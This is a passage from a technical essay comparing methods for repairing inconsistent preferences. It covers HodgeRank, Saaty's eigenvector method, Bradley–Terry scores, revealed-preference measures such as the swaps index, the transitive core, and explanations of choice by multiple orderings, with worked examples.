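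The residual also depends on how the analyst measures strength. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. When they measured strength by the average difference in stars, 77% of the data was cyclic. When they used the share of customers who rated one film higher minus the share who rated it lower, 30% was. The two measures also rank *Witness* and *October Sky* in opposite orders. Under the second measure, the two films' scores differ by only 0.004, and two triangles containing the pair have average circulations about four times as large. The paper reports a cyclic share of 1.15 for a third measure, based on ratios of ratings, but that can't be right because a least-squares residual never exceeds the data.

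### Other ways to measure the error

Squaring the errors gives large ones a lot of influence, so the preference for D over A dominates the fit. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors, which is less sensitive to outliers and requires linear programming. A third option is to make the largest error as small as possible. The tropical eigenvector does this. It comes from max-plus algebra, in which taking the maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. Its scores satisfy

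max over j of (Y(i,j) + s(j)) = λ + s(i)

for every option i, where λ is the highest average strength per arrow around any loop. In the example, the loops A over B over D over A and A over C over D over A both average 8/3. No set of scores can have a largest error below 8/3, because the errors around either loop must add up to 8, and the tropical eigenvector achieves exactly that.

| What the scores minimise | A | B | C | D | Ordering |
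|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | B, D, C, A |
| Sum of absolute errors | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | A, B, C, D |
| Largest error | −1.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.92 | D, then B and C tied, then A |

Each method puts a different option first. The absolute-error fit treats the preference for D over A as an outlier, missing it by 7.5 to match the other comparisons to within 0.5. Its solution isn't unique, because B's and D's scores can move together by up to half a unit in either direction. The ordering stays A, B, C, D, except for ties at either end of that range.

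### Ratios and the eigenvector method

Decision analysts often ask how many times better one option is than another. This is the usual question in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for weighing criteria and options. The answers, normally between 1 and 9, go into a table where a(i,j) is how many times better option i is than option j, and a(j,i) = 1/a(i,j). The answers are consistent if a(i,j) × a(j,k) = a(i,k) for all i, j and k, in which case there are weights w such that a(i,j) = w(i)/w(j) exactly.

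Saaty's weights for inconsistent tables come from the principal eigenvector, which satisfies

Σ a(i,j) × w(j) = λ × w(i)

where the sum runs over all j and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. Each term a(i,j) × w(j) is an estimate of w(i) from one comparison, and the method makes the weight proportional to the sum of these estimates. If the answers are consistent, all the estimates agree and λ equals n. Otherwise λ is larger, so Saaty used (λ − n)/(n − 1) to measure inconsistency. Dividing it by the average value for random tables gives the consistency ratio, and he considered anything below 0.1 acceptable.

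The main alternative to the eigenvector method is the row geometric mean, which multiplies the n entries in a row and takes the nth root. The logarithm of this weight is the average of the logarithms in the row, so the method is HodgeRank applied to the logarithms of the ratios. Bozóki and Csató (2026) write in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* that the geometric mean has stronger axiomatic support, but the eigenvector method remains the most popular. The two methods give the same relative weights when there are three options.

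Applying these methods to the four-option example requires choosing what ratio a unit of strength stands for. If each unit multiplies the preference by 1.5, the agent likes D about 7.6 times as much as A; if it multiplies the preference by 1.05, she likes D only 1.28 times as much. The geometric mean gives B, D, C, A in both cases, because changing the factor multiplies all the logarithms by the same amount. The eigenvector gives D, B, C, A with a factor of 1.5 and B, D, C, A with a factor of 1.05. As the factor approaches 1, the eigenvector approaches the geometric mean. As the factor grows, the logarithms of the eigenvector's weights, suitably rescaled, approach the tropical scores.

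The consistency ratio depends on the factor even more strongly. It is about 0.59 when the factor is 1.5 and 0.007 when the factor is 1.05, so the second table passes Saaty's test easily. Yet in both tables 90% of the variation in the logarithms is cyclic. The consistency ratio measures the absolute size of the contradictions, so an agent with weak preferences can pass the test even if those preferences are almost entirely circular.

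The eigenvector weights can also depend on whether the analyst asks how much better or how much worse one option is than another. The second question produces the same table with rows and columns swapped, so inverting its eigenvector should give the same weights, but with four or more options it often doesn't. In the example with a factor of 1.5, asking "how much better" puts D first and asking "how much worse" puts B first. Bozóki and Csató give a case with five options in which the two questions produce exactly opposite rankings, though all the weights lie between 19% and 21%. In another case, with a consistency ratio below 0.1, the top two options have weights of 38% and 33%, and the other form of the question roughly swaps those weights. The geometric mean gives the same weights either way.

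Combining tables of judgements can also change which option comes out on top, even when the tables agree on it. Bozóki and Csató describe two tables that each put the first of five options on top, but taking the geometric mean of the tables entry by entry puts the second option on top. They discuss this as a problem for groups, but it could also happen when an analyst averages one person's answers from two different days.

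### Testing the eigenvector method for monotonicity

If an agent changes one answer in an option's favour, that option should not do worse. Csató and Petróczy (2021) formalise this as two axioms in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*. Rank monotonicity requires that increasing a(i,j) never moves option i below an option it previously matched or beat. Weight monotonicity requires that the increase never reduces i's share of the total weight.

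The geometric mean satisfies both. A larger a(i,j) raises the product in i's row, lowers the product in j's row and leaves the other rows' products unchanged. The eigenvector method satisfies neither. In a counterexample with six options, the agent raises the first option's rating against the second from 0.3 to 0.5, and the fifth option overtakes the first. The fifth option's weight depends partly on the first option's weight, so it also rises, and here it rises more.

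To see how often this happens, Csató and Petróczy generated tables with random entries from Saaty's scale and raised each entry above the diagonal by one step. They checked all 24,137,569 possible tables with four options and found no violations. With five options, 0.47% of the tables allowed at least one violation of rank monotonicity, and with ten options 1.05% did. At most 0.08% allowed a violation of weight monotonicity. Only about 2% of very inconsistent tables violated rank monotonicity, and no nearly consistent ones did. Human answers are presumably more consistent than random tables, so the problem is probably even rarer in practice. It is still a reason to prefer the geometric mean, which avoids the problem and is easier to compute.

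### Scores as probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model treats contradictions as noise. Each option has a score, and the agent chooses i over j with probability

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

Options with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring option odds of about three to one. Mistakes therefore become rarer as the scores get further apart, unlike in a model with the same error rate for every pair. The usual method is to choose the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Jiang and colleagues note that HodgeRank can also be applied to the logarithm of the observed odds for each pair, since under the model the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two scores.

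At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If the four-option example contains one answer per pair, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so the model ties A with B and C with D. It gives A and B each three-to-one odds of beating C or D. If the strengths are instead counts of repeated answers, so that the agent chose D over A five times out of five, the model ranks them B, C, D, A, with C barely ahead of D.

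Perfectly consistent answers push the scores to extremes. If X beats Y every time, a larger gap between them always fits better, so the best scores are infinite unless the analyst adds a penalty for extreme values. Conflicting preferences and indifference can also produce the same scores. An agent who always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X gets three equal scores, as does an agent who answers at random.

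A neural network can also fit such scores, as Kirchner's did, and the reward models used to train language models rely on the same formula. Kirchner's success with 10% random comparisons supports fitting scores when the contradictions are independent errors, but it is not evidence that the scores mean much when the contradictions are systematic.

### HodgeRank against minimal editing

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares HodgeRank with minimal editing on graphs without strengths, giving every arrow a strength of 1. HodgeRank is fast and always returns a single ordering, which may contain ties. In the four-option example, it ties A with B and C with D, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

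The essay's main test is how well each procedure preserves the maximal consistent subsets, the largest groups of options that the agent already ranks without contradiction:

| Options | All subsets survive: minimal editing | All subsets survive: HodgeRank | Average share preserved: minimal editing | Average share preserved: HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.4% | 96.5% | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 87.5% | 0.969 | 0.932 |
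| 6 | 79.4% | 75.8% | 0.950 | 0.879 |
| 7 | 69.3% | 63.9% | 0.932 | 0.831 |

With five options, HodgeRank preserves every subset in more graphs than minimal editing does, but it preserves a smaller share of subsets on average. Its advantage in preserving every subset disappears with six options, where the figures come from random samples. The advantage may also come partly from ties, because the test seems to count a tie as preserving a preference in either direction. For a cycle of three options, HodgeRank ties all three and passes, while each ordering from minimal editing reverses one preference. The minimal-editing percentages are also uncertain, because they don't match the counts printed beside them for three to five options. For five, the printed count would give 23.3% instead of 80.1%.

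niplav also conjectures that if every option in one group beats every option outside it, HodgeRank keeps that group on top. This held for every graph with up to five options and for random graphs with up to 13. It holds at best for equal strengths, because in the earlier example X beats both Y and Z and still comes second.

### Continuous options and lotteries

The same decomposition works when options vary continuously. Aird and Shovelain (2020), whose approach the essay summarises, represent a person's situation as a point in a space with dimensions such as wealth and security. An arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move. A utility function exists only if the arrows all point uphill on some landscape. If they have curl, the person could follow her preferences around a loop and return to her starting point. The Helmholtz decomposition, the continuous counterpart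 of HodgeRank's split, separates the uphill part of the arrows from the circulating part.

Weighted arrows can't record the Allais pattern, however. If the options are the three prizes and winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring L1 to L2 means that 100 million is worth more than 10/11 of what 500 million is worth, and preferring L4 to L3 means that it is worth less. A single set of weights on the arrows between the prizes can express only one of these preferences. niplav considers drawing a second arrow in the opposite direction, which would show that a conflict exists but not which lotteries it concerns. If the options are instead the four lotteries, the graph has an arrow from L1 to L2 and another from L4 to L3, with no loop, and HodgeRank fits both perfectly. This graph doesn't show the contradiction because it omits the probabilities inside the lotteries.

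## Finding the ordering nearest to a record of choices

An analyst often has no stated comparisons, only a record of what someone chose, such as dishes from menus or groceries at known prices. Economists infer preferences from such a record using revealed preference, the rule that picking x when y is available reveals a preference for x over y. One choice from a menu of ten dishes gives nine comparisons, and comparisons from different menus can contradict each other.

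### When one ordering explains every choice

Suppose a person makes one choice from each menu. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she ever chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. If the record covers every possible menu, a single strict ordering explains all her choices exactly when they satisfy this axiom. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes how to find that ordering by ranking her choice from the full menu first, her choice from the remaining options second, and so on. With n options, this takes at most n steps.

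They add that the axiom is enough even when some menus are missing, but this is not true in general. If the four-option example consists of one choice from each of its six pairs, no two choices can violate the weak axiom, because no pair appears twice. The choices still form three cycles. For an incomplete record, the right condition is the strong axiom, which rules out revealed-preference cycles of any length. A similar test applies to a shopper, who reveals a preference for the basket she buys over every other basket she could have afforded.

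### Measuring contradictions in money

Suppose a shopper buys basket X for $100 on Monday, when basket Y would have cost $90. On Tuesday, after prices change, she buys Y for $100 when X would have cost $80. Her first purchase reveals a preference for X over Y, and her second reveals the reverse.

In 1973 Sydney Afriat proposed shrinking all budgets by the same percentage until the contradictions vanish. If both budgets shrink by 10%, Y no longer counts as affordable on Monday, because by convention a basket that costs exactly the reduced budget is out of reach. Monday's purchase then no longer shows a preference for X over Y, while Tuesday's purchase still ranks Y over X. The required reduction is 0.10, so the efficiency is 0.90.

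Later measures differ in how they price a mistake and how they combine the prices. In 2015, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester wrote several of them in the same form. Take any candidate ordering. An observation is a mistake under that ordering if the menu contained something the ordering ranks above the option chosen. Each measure assigns a cost to every mistake and finds the ordering with the lowest overall cost:

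| Measure | Cost of one mistake | Overall cost |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat (1973) | Share of the budget one must remove to put every better option out of reach | Largest cost |
| Varian (1990) | The same share | Average cost |
| Houtman and Maks (1985) | 1 | Average cost |
| Swaps index (2015) | Number of better options on the menu | Average cost |

Observations without a mistake add nothing to the Houtman–Maks index, which is the smallest share of observations that one must drop to make the rest consistent.

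For the shopper, the ordering X over Y makes Tuesday's purchase a mistake costing 0.20, and Y over X makes Monday's a mistake costing 0.10. Afriat's and Varian's measures both select Y over X, with values of 0.10 and 0.05. Houtman and Maks's measure gives a tie, because dropping either purchase removes the inconsistency. If she makes Monday's purchase nine times and Tuesday's once, Varian's measure is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 for X over Y and 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 for Y over X, so it now selects X over Y, as does Houtman and Maks's. Afriat's still selects Y over X, since it depends only on the size of the largest mistake, regardless of how often she makes it.

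The money pump index of Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) instead adds up the money a trader could extract. The trader buys Y at Monday's price of $90 and sells it to her at Tuesday's price of $100. The trader also buys X at Tuesday's price of $80 and sells it to her at Monday's price of $100, for a total gain of $30. The index includes every cycle in the data. It measures the inconsistency but doesn't repair it, because the calculation doesn't involve a candidate ordering.

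Prices are a poor guide to how much a mistake matters to the person making it. If Y had cost $75 on Monday instead of $90, Afriat's measure would have ranked X above Y, even though the buyer bought the same baskets.

### The swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester's own measure uses no prices. If f(A,a) is the share of observations in which the person chooses a from menu A, the swaps index is the minimum, over all strict orderings P, of

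Σ f(A,a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a).

The swaps index gets its name because each option ranked above the chosen one would have to swap places with it to make the choice optimal. The ordering that minimises the total swaps is the repaired preference, and the minimum measures how badly that ordering fits the recorded choices. Orderings can tie for the minimum, but ties are rare if the choice frequencies can take any value.

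A small case, which Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use for a different purpose, takes only a few lines by hand. Someone chooses tea from tea and coffee, coffee from coffee and juice, juice from tea and juice, and tea when all three are on offer. The swaps for each ordering are:

| Ordering | Tea from tea, coffee | Coffee from coffee, juice | Juice from tea, juice | Tea from all three | Total |
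|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Coffee, tea, juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The nearest ordering is tea, coffee, juice. With four equally frequent observations, the index is 1/4.

This calculation is equivalent to the weighted reversal rule. If each choice counts as one comparison between the chosen option and each rejected one, the total number of swaps equals the total weight of the comparisons that the ordering contradicts. Finding the nearest ordering is therefore just as hard. The four-option example again gives the ordering A, B, C, D if it consists of one choice per pair, and B, C, D, A if the strengths are numbers of repeated choices. The index is 1/6 in both cases.

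The main argument for the swaps index is that it finds the true ordering under fairly general kinds of error. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true ordering minimises the number of swaps if, for any two options, the person picks the better one more often than the worse one, counting all menus that contain both. Any other ordering ranks some pair of adjacent options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the choices in which she took one while the other was available, and it lowers the total because she took the better one more often. Repeating such exchanges eventually gives the true ordering. The condition holds if she adds an independent random error to each option's utility, or if she occasionally overlooks the best option and takes another at random.

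Dropping the fewest observations can fail under the same condition. Suppose a person's true ordering is tea, coffee, juice. When offered coffee and juice, she happens to choose coffee 10 times and juice 12 times. When offered all three, she chooses tea 40 times, coffee 20 times and juice 5 times. Under the true ordering, 37 choices are mistakes, but under tea, juice, coffee only 35 are, so Houtman and Maks's measure selects the wrong ordering. It leaves out how much more often she chose coffee than juice from the larger menu. The swaps index reflects this difference and selects the true ordering, with 42 swaps against 55.

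The swaps index can also fail. A shopper who rarely notices the bottom shelf will rarely choose her favourite cereal if it is there, so the condition doesn't hold. The index also measures loss crudely, by counting the better options a person passed over. If a menu offers nine nearly identical coffees and the person takes tea, an ordering that ranks the coffees above tea gets nine swaps for what may be one small mistake. Apesteguia and Ballester allow each pair of options to have its own weight, which could correct both problems, but the analyst has to supply the weights from other evidence.

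To compare the indices, they used an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) with 128 participants: 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 twenty-one-year-olds. Each participant chose a bundle of two goods from each of 11 menus. Choices were inconsistent for 74% of the seven-year-olds, 38% of the eleven-year-olds and 35% of the twenty-one-year-olds. The swaps index ranked these 58 inconsistent participants in almost the same order as Houtman and Maks's measure, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its correlation with Afriat's measure was only 0.51.

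The measures disagree more for some participants. One needs to drop only two of the 11 choices to become consistent, but needs five swaps. Another needs to drop three choices but needs only three swaps, so the two measures disagree about who is more consistent. A third has a fairly low Afriat index of 0.125 despite needing six swaps. In this sample, at least, whether mistakes are measured in money or in rank matters more than whether the measure counts mistakes or swaps.

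### Keeping only what choices never contradict

All of these orderings contradict some of the person's choices, but Bernheim and Rangel propose an unambiguous choice relation that doesn't. It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the drinks record, tea ranks above coffee and coffee above juice, but tea and juice are not ranked against each other because she has chosen each while the other was available.

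As this example shows, the relation need not be transitive, but it never contains a cycle as long as the data include every finite menu. Suppose there were a cycle. On the menu containing only the options in the cycle, each option would be ranked below another, which means the person never chooses it when that other option is available. She would therefore choose nothing from this menu, which contradicts the fact that she chooses something from every menu.

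This argument fails if the record lacks the relevant menu. If the drinks record contained only the three choices from pairs, the rule would give tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. If the four-option example records only choices from pairs, the rule keeps all six comparisons and therefore all three cycles. The rule can resolve these cycles only if the record also includes choices from larger menus.

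Bernheim and Rangel defend the relation on the grounds that it never ranks what a person chooses from a menu below another option on that menu. They prove that every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. They don't ask what the person "really" prefers, since in their view choices can guide welfare judgements without revealing anything deeper.

The same idea covers choices that change with the presentation. In 2008, Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein published work that defines a choice problem as a menu together with a frame, such as the order of a list or a default option. A frame can affect what a person chooses but not how good the options are for her. Bernheim and Rangel independently introduced the same distinction. They rank x above y only if she never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. According to Bernheim and Rangel, Salant and Rubinstein's version requires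 only that she choose x from the pair x and y under every frame. If each frame produces its own coherent ordering, and every menu can occur under every frame, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks x above y exactly when all those orderings do. A different approach treats the separate orderings as the explanation of her behaviour.

To decide whether a feature belongs to the option or the frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether it would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. Now suppose someone chooses x on the day but y the day before. If a planner chose for her, the option would no longer be "chosen by her on the day", so the timing of her choice is part of the frame, and her two choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that other analysts may classify features differently and get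 different rankings.

### The transitive core

Another cautious rule works directly on stated or revealed comparisons and needs no larger menus. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a complete relation that may contain cycles. In its transitive core, x is at least as good as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If z is at least as good as x in the original relation, z is also at least as good as y.
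- If y is at least as good as z in the original relation, x is also at least as good as z.

A preference for x over y survives only if no third option contradicts it. When all the original preferences are strict, a preference survives unless it is part of a cycle of three options.

In the four-option example, the cycle A over B over D over A eliminates three of the preferences, and the cycle A over C over D over A eliminates two more, A over C and C over D. Only B over C survives, because A beats both B and C, and both beat D. The core therefore ranks only one of the six pairs, and it ranks none when there are just three options in a cycle.

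Nishimura proves that the core is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One prevents the rule from ranking x above y if the person revealed a strict preference for y over x. Another requires it to keep any preference that lies on no cycle. A third, upward consistency, requires it to rank x above y if, for every other option z, it would do so from the data on x, y and z alone. Because of this axiom, the core keeps B over C even though that preference lies on a cycle of all four options. The axiom is questionable because a money pump works as well on a cycle of four options as on a cycle of three.

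The core can discard much more than seems necessary. Suppose someone ranks ten jobs consistently, except that she prefers the worst to the best. Each of her 45 comparisons is then part of some cycle. Reversing that one preference restores a complete ordering, but the core drops every comparison that involves the best or the worst job and keeps only the 28 among the other eight. This is excessive if the exception was a slip, but if she had a reason for it, the positions of both jobs really are in doubt.

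The core does much better when inconsistencies come from differences too small to notice. For example, a coffee drinker who likes sweeter coffee may be unable to taste a difference of one gram of sugar or less. In a long series of cups, each slightly less than a gram sweeter than the last, she is indifferent between neighboring cups but prefers the last cup to the first. Nishimura shows that the core recovers her complete ordering by sweetness if sweetness varies continuously over more than two grams. For any two cups of different sweetness that she can't tell apart, there is a third that she can tell apart from only one of them, and this reveals which of the two is sweeter.

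Removing intransitivity isn't enough for lotteries, because the Allais pattern involves no cycle. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) defines a similar core that must also satisfy independence, so it contains neither of the two Allais preferences.

### When the cautious rules contradict the nearest ordering

One might expect a cautious ranking to be the part of the nearest ordering that nobody could dispute. An example from Apesteguia and Ballester shows otherwise. With 100 choices among the same three drinks, it might look like this:

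| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Tea | 45 |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | 45 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | Coffee | 5 |
| Tea, juice | Juice | 5 |

The swaps index gives the ordering tea, coffee, juice, which takes 10 swaps, while any other ordering takes at least 45. The unambiguous choice relation puts coffee above juice but juice above tea, because the person never chose tea when juice was available. The transitive core starts by treating tea and coffee as equal, since the person has chosen each when the other was available. It then puts coffee above tea, because coffee ranks above juice and tea ranks below it, even though the person chose tea over coffee on 45 of 50 occasions.

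If the five choices of juice over tea were slips, the swaps index is clearly the better guide. But if she would always choose juice over tea, those five choices are as informative about that pair as the 45 are about tea and coffee, which are more numerous only because she faced that menu more often. The index weights conflicts by how often they arise, which makes sense for errors but needs a separate justification when her preferences really do conflict.

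### How much survives

The usual objection to cautious rules is that they may rank almost no pairs. A single reversal removes a pair from the unambiguous choice relation, and each additional menu or frame could produce one. Bernheim and Rangel concede that inconsistencies across all conceivable situations might make choice useless as a guide to welfare, so they propose excluding situations that confuse or manipulate the person. The ranking then depends heavily on which choices are excluded. They also show that when departures from consistency are small, the relation is close to the ordinary preference ordering.

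Whether the objection matters in practice is an empirical question, which Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, investigated with two data sets. In one, 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu of the available plans, and 53% of them had cycles in their revealed preferences. The other contained ten years of scanned grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households, all of which had cycles. For the people with cycles, Bouacida and Martin counted how many options on each menu the cautious relations left as possible best choices:

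| Data | Unambiguous choice relation | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|
| Payment plans | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Groceries | 1.31 | 1.60 |

They also used Selten's index, which is the share of choices a relation predicts correctly minus the share of options it allows. For people with cycles in the grocery data, it averaged 0.95 for the unambiguous choice relation and 0.94 for the core, out of a possible 0.96. For the payment plans, the averages were 0.46 and 0.44 out of a possible 0.58.

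The grocery result is more impressive because its maximum corresponds to menus of about 25 options. The students' maximum of 0.58 implies that their menus typically held only two or three plans, so narrowing them to 1.3 is a modest achievement. These figures come from testing the relations on the same choices used to construct them, but Bouacida and Martin also report high predictive power on other choices.

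This answers only part of the objection. A relation can identify the best option on most menus while ranking few of the others. If someone prefers A to B1 and B2 but chooses inconsistently between B1 and B2, the missing ranking between those two matters only when A is unavailable. Because the grocery data didn't include every possible menu, the unambiguous choice relation still had cycles for 19% of households, while the transitive core had none. An analyst who needs a complete ordering must still use another rule to fill the gaps.

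Rubinstein and Salant (2012) proposed adding a model of how the choices became distorted. As Nishimura describes their approach, the analyst observes one preference ordering per frame and looks for the hidden welfare ordering behind all of them. Suppose advertising can only raise the advertised drink in someone's ranking and leaves the order of the others unchanged. With tea advertised, she ranks coffee, tea, juice; with juice advertised, she ranks juice, coffee, tea. The only comparison the two rankings share is coffee above tea. The model also implies that coffee is above juice in her welfare ordering, because she ranked coffee above juice when neither was advertised, but it doesn't determine the order of tea and juice.

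A model can also remove rankings that the cautious rules would keep. If every observation comes from a shop that advertises tea, and the person always takes tea over coffee, no choice contradicts that ranking, so the unambiguous choice relation includes it. Under the advertising model, the advertisement may entirely explain the ranking. The cautious rules protect against biases that vary between observations, but they treat a constant bias as a preference. The model avoids this mistake only if it describes the distortion correctly, which the choices alone can't confirm.

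## Explaining choices with several orderings instead of one

Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions* contains a well-known example of a diner whose choices look inconsistent. In one version, he takes chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The swaps index would count one of these choices as a mistake. But a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a skilled cook, and the diner may trust only a skilled cook with a steak. If so, he has one ordering for ordinary restaurants and another for good ones.

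Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, turn this idea into a general method. Given one choice from every possible menu, they look for the fewest strict orderings such that each choice is the best option on its menu under at least one of them. A single ordering is enough to explain a choice, whereas a set of utility functions for incomplete preferences yields a preference only when all the functions agree.

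The number of orderings can differ from the number of motives. Suppose someone picks the most moral option unless it requires too great a sacrifice, and otherwise picks whatever is best for herself. If she can give £100 to charity or keep it, she gives it. If she can also donate a kidney, the most moral option is too great a sacrifice, so she keeps the money. These choices require two orderings. But if she picks the most moral option whenever it is moral enough, and otherwise the best one for herself, one ordering is enough. It ranks the sufficiently moral options first, by how moral they are, and then the rest by how good they are for her.

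### How many orderings are enough

N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options. Suppose b is an option she does not choose from the full menu, and each of the other N − 1 options has an ordering that puts it first and b second. If she chooses an option other than b, the ordering with that option first explains her choice. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and b is the best available option in the ordering that puts a missing option first.

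No record of choices can therefore refute the method, as *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) notes. An explanation is interesting only if it uses few orderings, but Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice patterns that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero as N grows.

The proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose N − 2 or fewer orderings explain a pattern. If two orderings have the same option on top, moving that option to the bottom of one of them leaves every choice explained, so we can assume that all the top options differ. At least two options, a and b, are then never on top. Label them so that at most half of the orderings rank a above b, and let T be the set of top options in the orderings that do. The person can never choose a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because every ordering that ranks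 a above b ranks something in T above a, and all the others rank b above a. Many menus contain a, b and all of T, and in a pattern picked at random, a is almost certainly the choice from at least one of them. With 20 options, the bound in the proof implies that fewer than 0.2% of all patterns can be explained by 18 or fewer orderings.

A small number of orderings is therefore evidence of structure, but only when there are many options and the record covers many menus. The diner has three options, and two orderings could explain any choices he made, so the count alone doesn't support the story about the cook.

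Choices between two options provide even less evidence. Any ordering and its reverse together explain every such choice, because one of them always ranks the chosen option higher. In the four-option example, the ordering A, B, C, D explains five of the six choices and its reverse explains the sixth. There are 12 pairs of opposite orderings, and each pair explains all six choices.

### Second best and median

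Some simple rules need more than one ordering even though they involve only one underlying ranking. Amartya Sen describes a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, and Daniel McFadden mentions diners who order the second-cheapest wine. With four options ranked 1 to 4, two orderings explain every choice of the second best:

| What the menu contains | Second best | Ordering that explains the choice |
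|---|---|---|
| Both 1 and 2 | 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Only 3 and 4 | 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| One of 1 and 2, together with 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| One of 1 and 2, together with 4 but not 3 | 4 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

Doubling the number of options adds only one ordering. Suppose n orderings explain the choices within the better half of the options, and n explain those within the worse half. Placing each ordering of the better half above a different ordering of the worse half gives n orderings of all the options. These explain the choice from every menu that has either no options or at least two from the better half. If a menu has exactly one, the second-best option, which is the one chosen, is the best of the worse half. One further ordering, which ranks the worse half first, from best to worst, explains all of these choices. Kalai and colleagues prove that no construction uses fewer orderings, so N options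 require log₂ N orderings, rounded up, or ten for a thousand options.

The median rule needs far more orderings. Under this rule, a voter places all the candidates on a line from left to right and, whenever an odd number of them stand, chooses the one in the middle. With N candidates in total, explaining these choices takes more than N − 6√N orderings and at most N − √N + 1. For 10,000 candidates, that is between 9,400 and 9,901, compared with 14 for the second-best rule. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter is better described as balancing two opposed considerations in every choice. Their method can't express this, because it assigns each menu to a single ordering.

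Even when a few orderings are enough to explain the choices, they may not resemble anyone's reasons. The ordering 2, 1, 4, 3 ranks the second-largest slice first, then the largest, the smallest and the third-largest, which is an odd preference. The guest probably wants a large slice without looking greedy. If the description of each option included how greedy it would look, a single ordering could explain her choices. Kalai and colleagues accept this criticism. They call their method crude and "context-free", and say that an analyst who knows about a missing motive should add it to the description of the options, even if a few orderings already fit. They defend the method for cases where only the choices are known.

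### Searching for the smallest set

Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the fewest orderings amounts to dividing the menus into as few groups as possible, each of which a single ordering can explain. The analyst draws an arrow from one menu to another if the person's choice from the first was also available on the second, but she rejected it there. A single ordering can explain a group exactly when the arrows within it form no cycle. The diner's two menus have arrows running both ways between them, so they need separate groups. As in a minimum repair, the analyst has to break cycles, but does so by moving menus into another group instead of overruling comparisons.

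Deciding whether a given number of orderings is enough is NP-complete if the record can contain any collection of menus. The problem appears easier when the record contains one choice from every menu. Trying all possible sets of orderings then takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any power of the size of the record. However, the record itself is very large. With just 10 options, there are about 1,000 menus, and the search may have to consider around 10^59 combinations of orderings.

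### Which ordering applies to a new menu

The academic choosing between three posts shows the appeal of using several orderings. Prestige ranks the posts full, associate, assistant, and pay ranks them in reverse. Together the two orderings explain all three of her choices and keep both considerations, whereas a single ordering would lose one. But they don't settle which post she should choose when all three are available, because the full professorship is best for prestige and the assistant professorship is best for pay.

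The orderings for the second-best rule have the same problem. They are exact opposites, so they disagree on all 11 menus with at least two options. Since either ordering can apply to any menu, they are compatible with 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns of choice, about a tenth of those possible with four options. Kalai and colleagues concede that the explanation of the diner's choices is appealing partly because it is so easy to say when each ordering applies, and they call for research on more structured explanations.

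*Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) studies choice with two preferences and an "ownership rule" that assigns each menu to one of them. Under monotone ownership, control may pass from one preference to the other as a menu grows, but not back. For example, a parent might let a child choose from small menus but take over for large ones. This rule can be tested using choices alone. Consistency requires that someone who chooses x from a menu still choose x when other options are removed. Monotone ownership allows at most one breach of this requirement as a menu grows step by step.

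The diner passes the test, because adding dishes to a menu never removes the frog's legs. The second-best rule fails, even though two orderings explain it. From options 3 and 4, the person takes 4. Adding option 2 makes her switch to 3, and then adding option 1 makes her switch to 2. These switches are two breaches in a row, so control would have to pass to the other ordering and back.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also consider a consensus rule. When two orderings have different top options, the rule selects the one that ranks higher in the other ordering. Once both orderings are known, this could settle choices from new menus. In the academic's case the rule needs a tie-breaker, because each ordering's top option comes last in the other.

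One can also avoid the question by keeping each ordering's best option. The academic would then keep the full and assistant professorships and drop the associate one. Unlike the original method, this version can fail to fit the data. According to *Choice and Market Design* (2021), it fits exactly the path-independent choices, which are those where splitting a menu into parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing from the combined results gives the same outcome as choosing from the whole menu.

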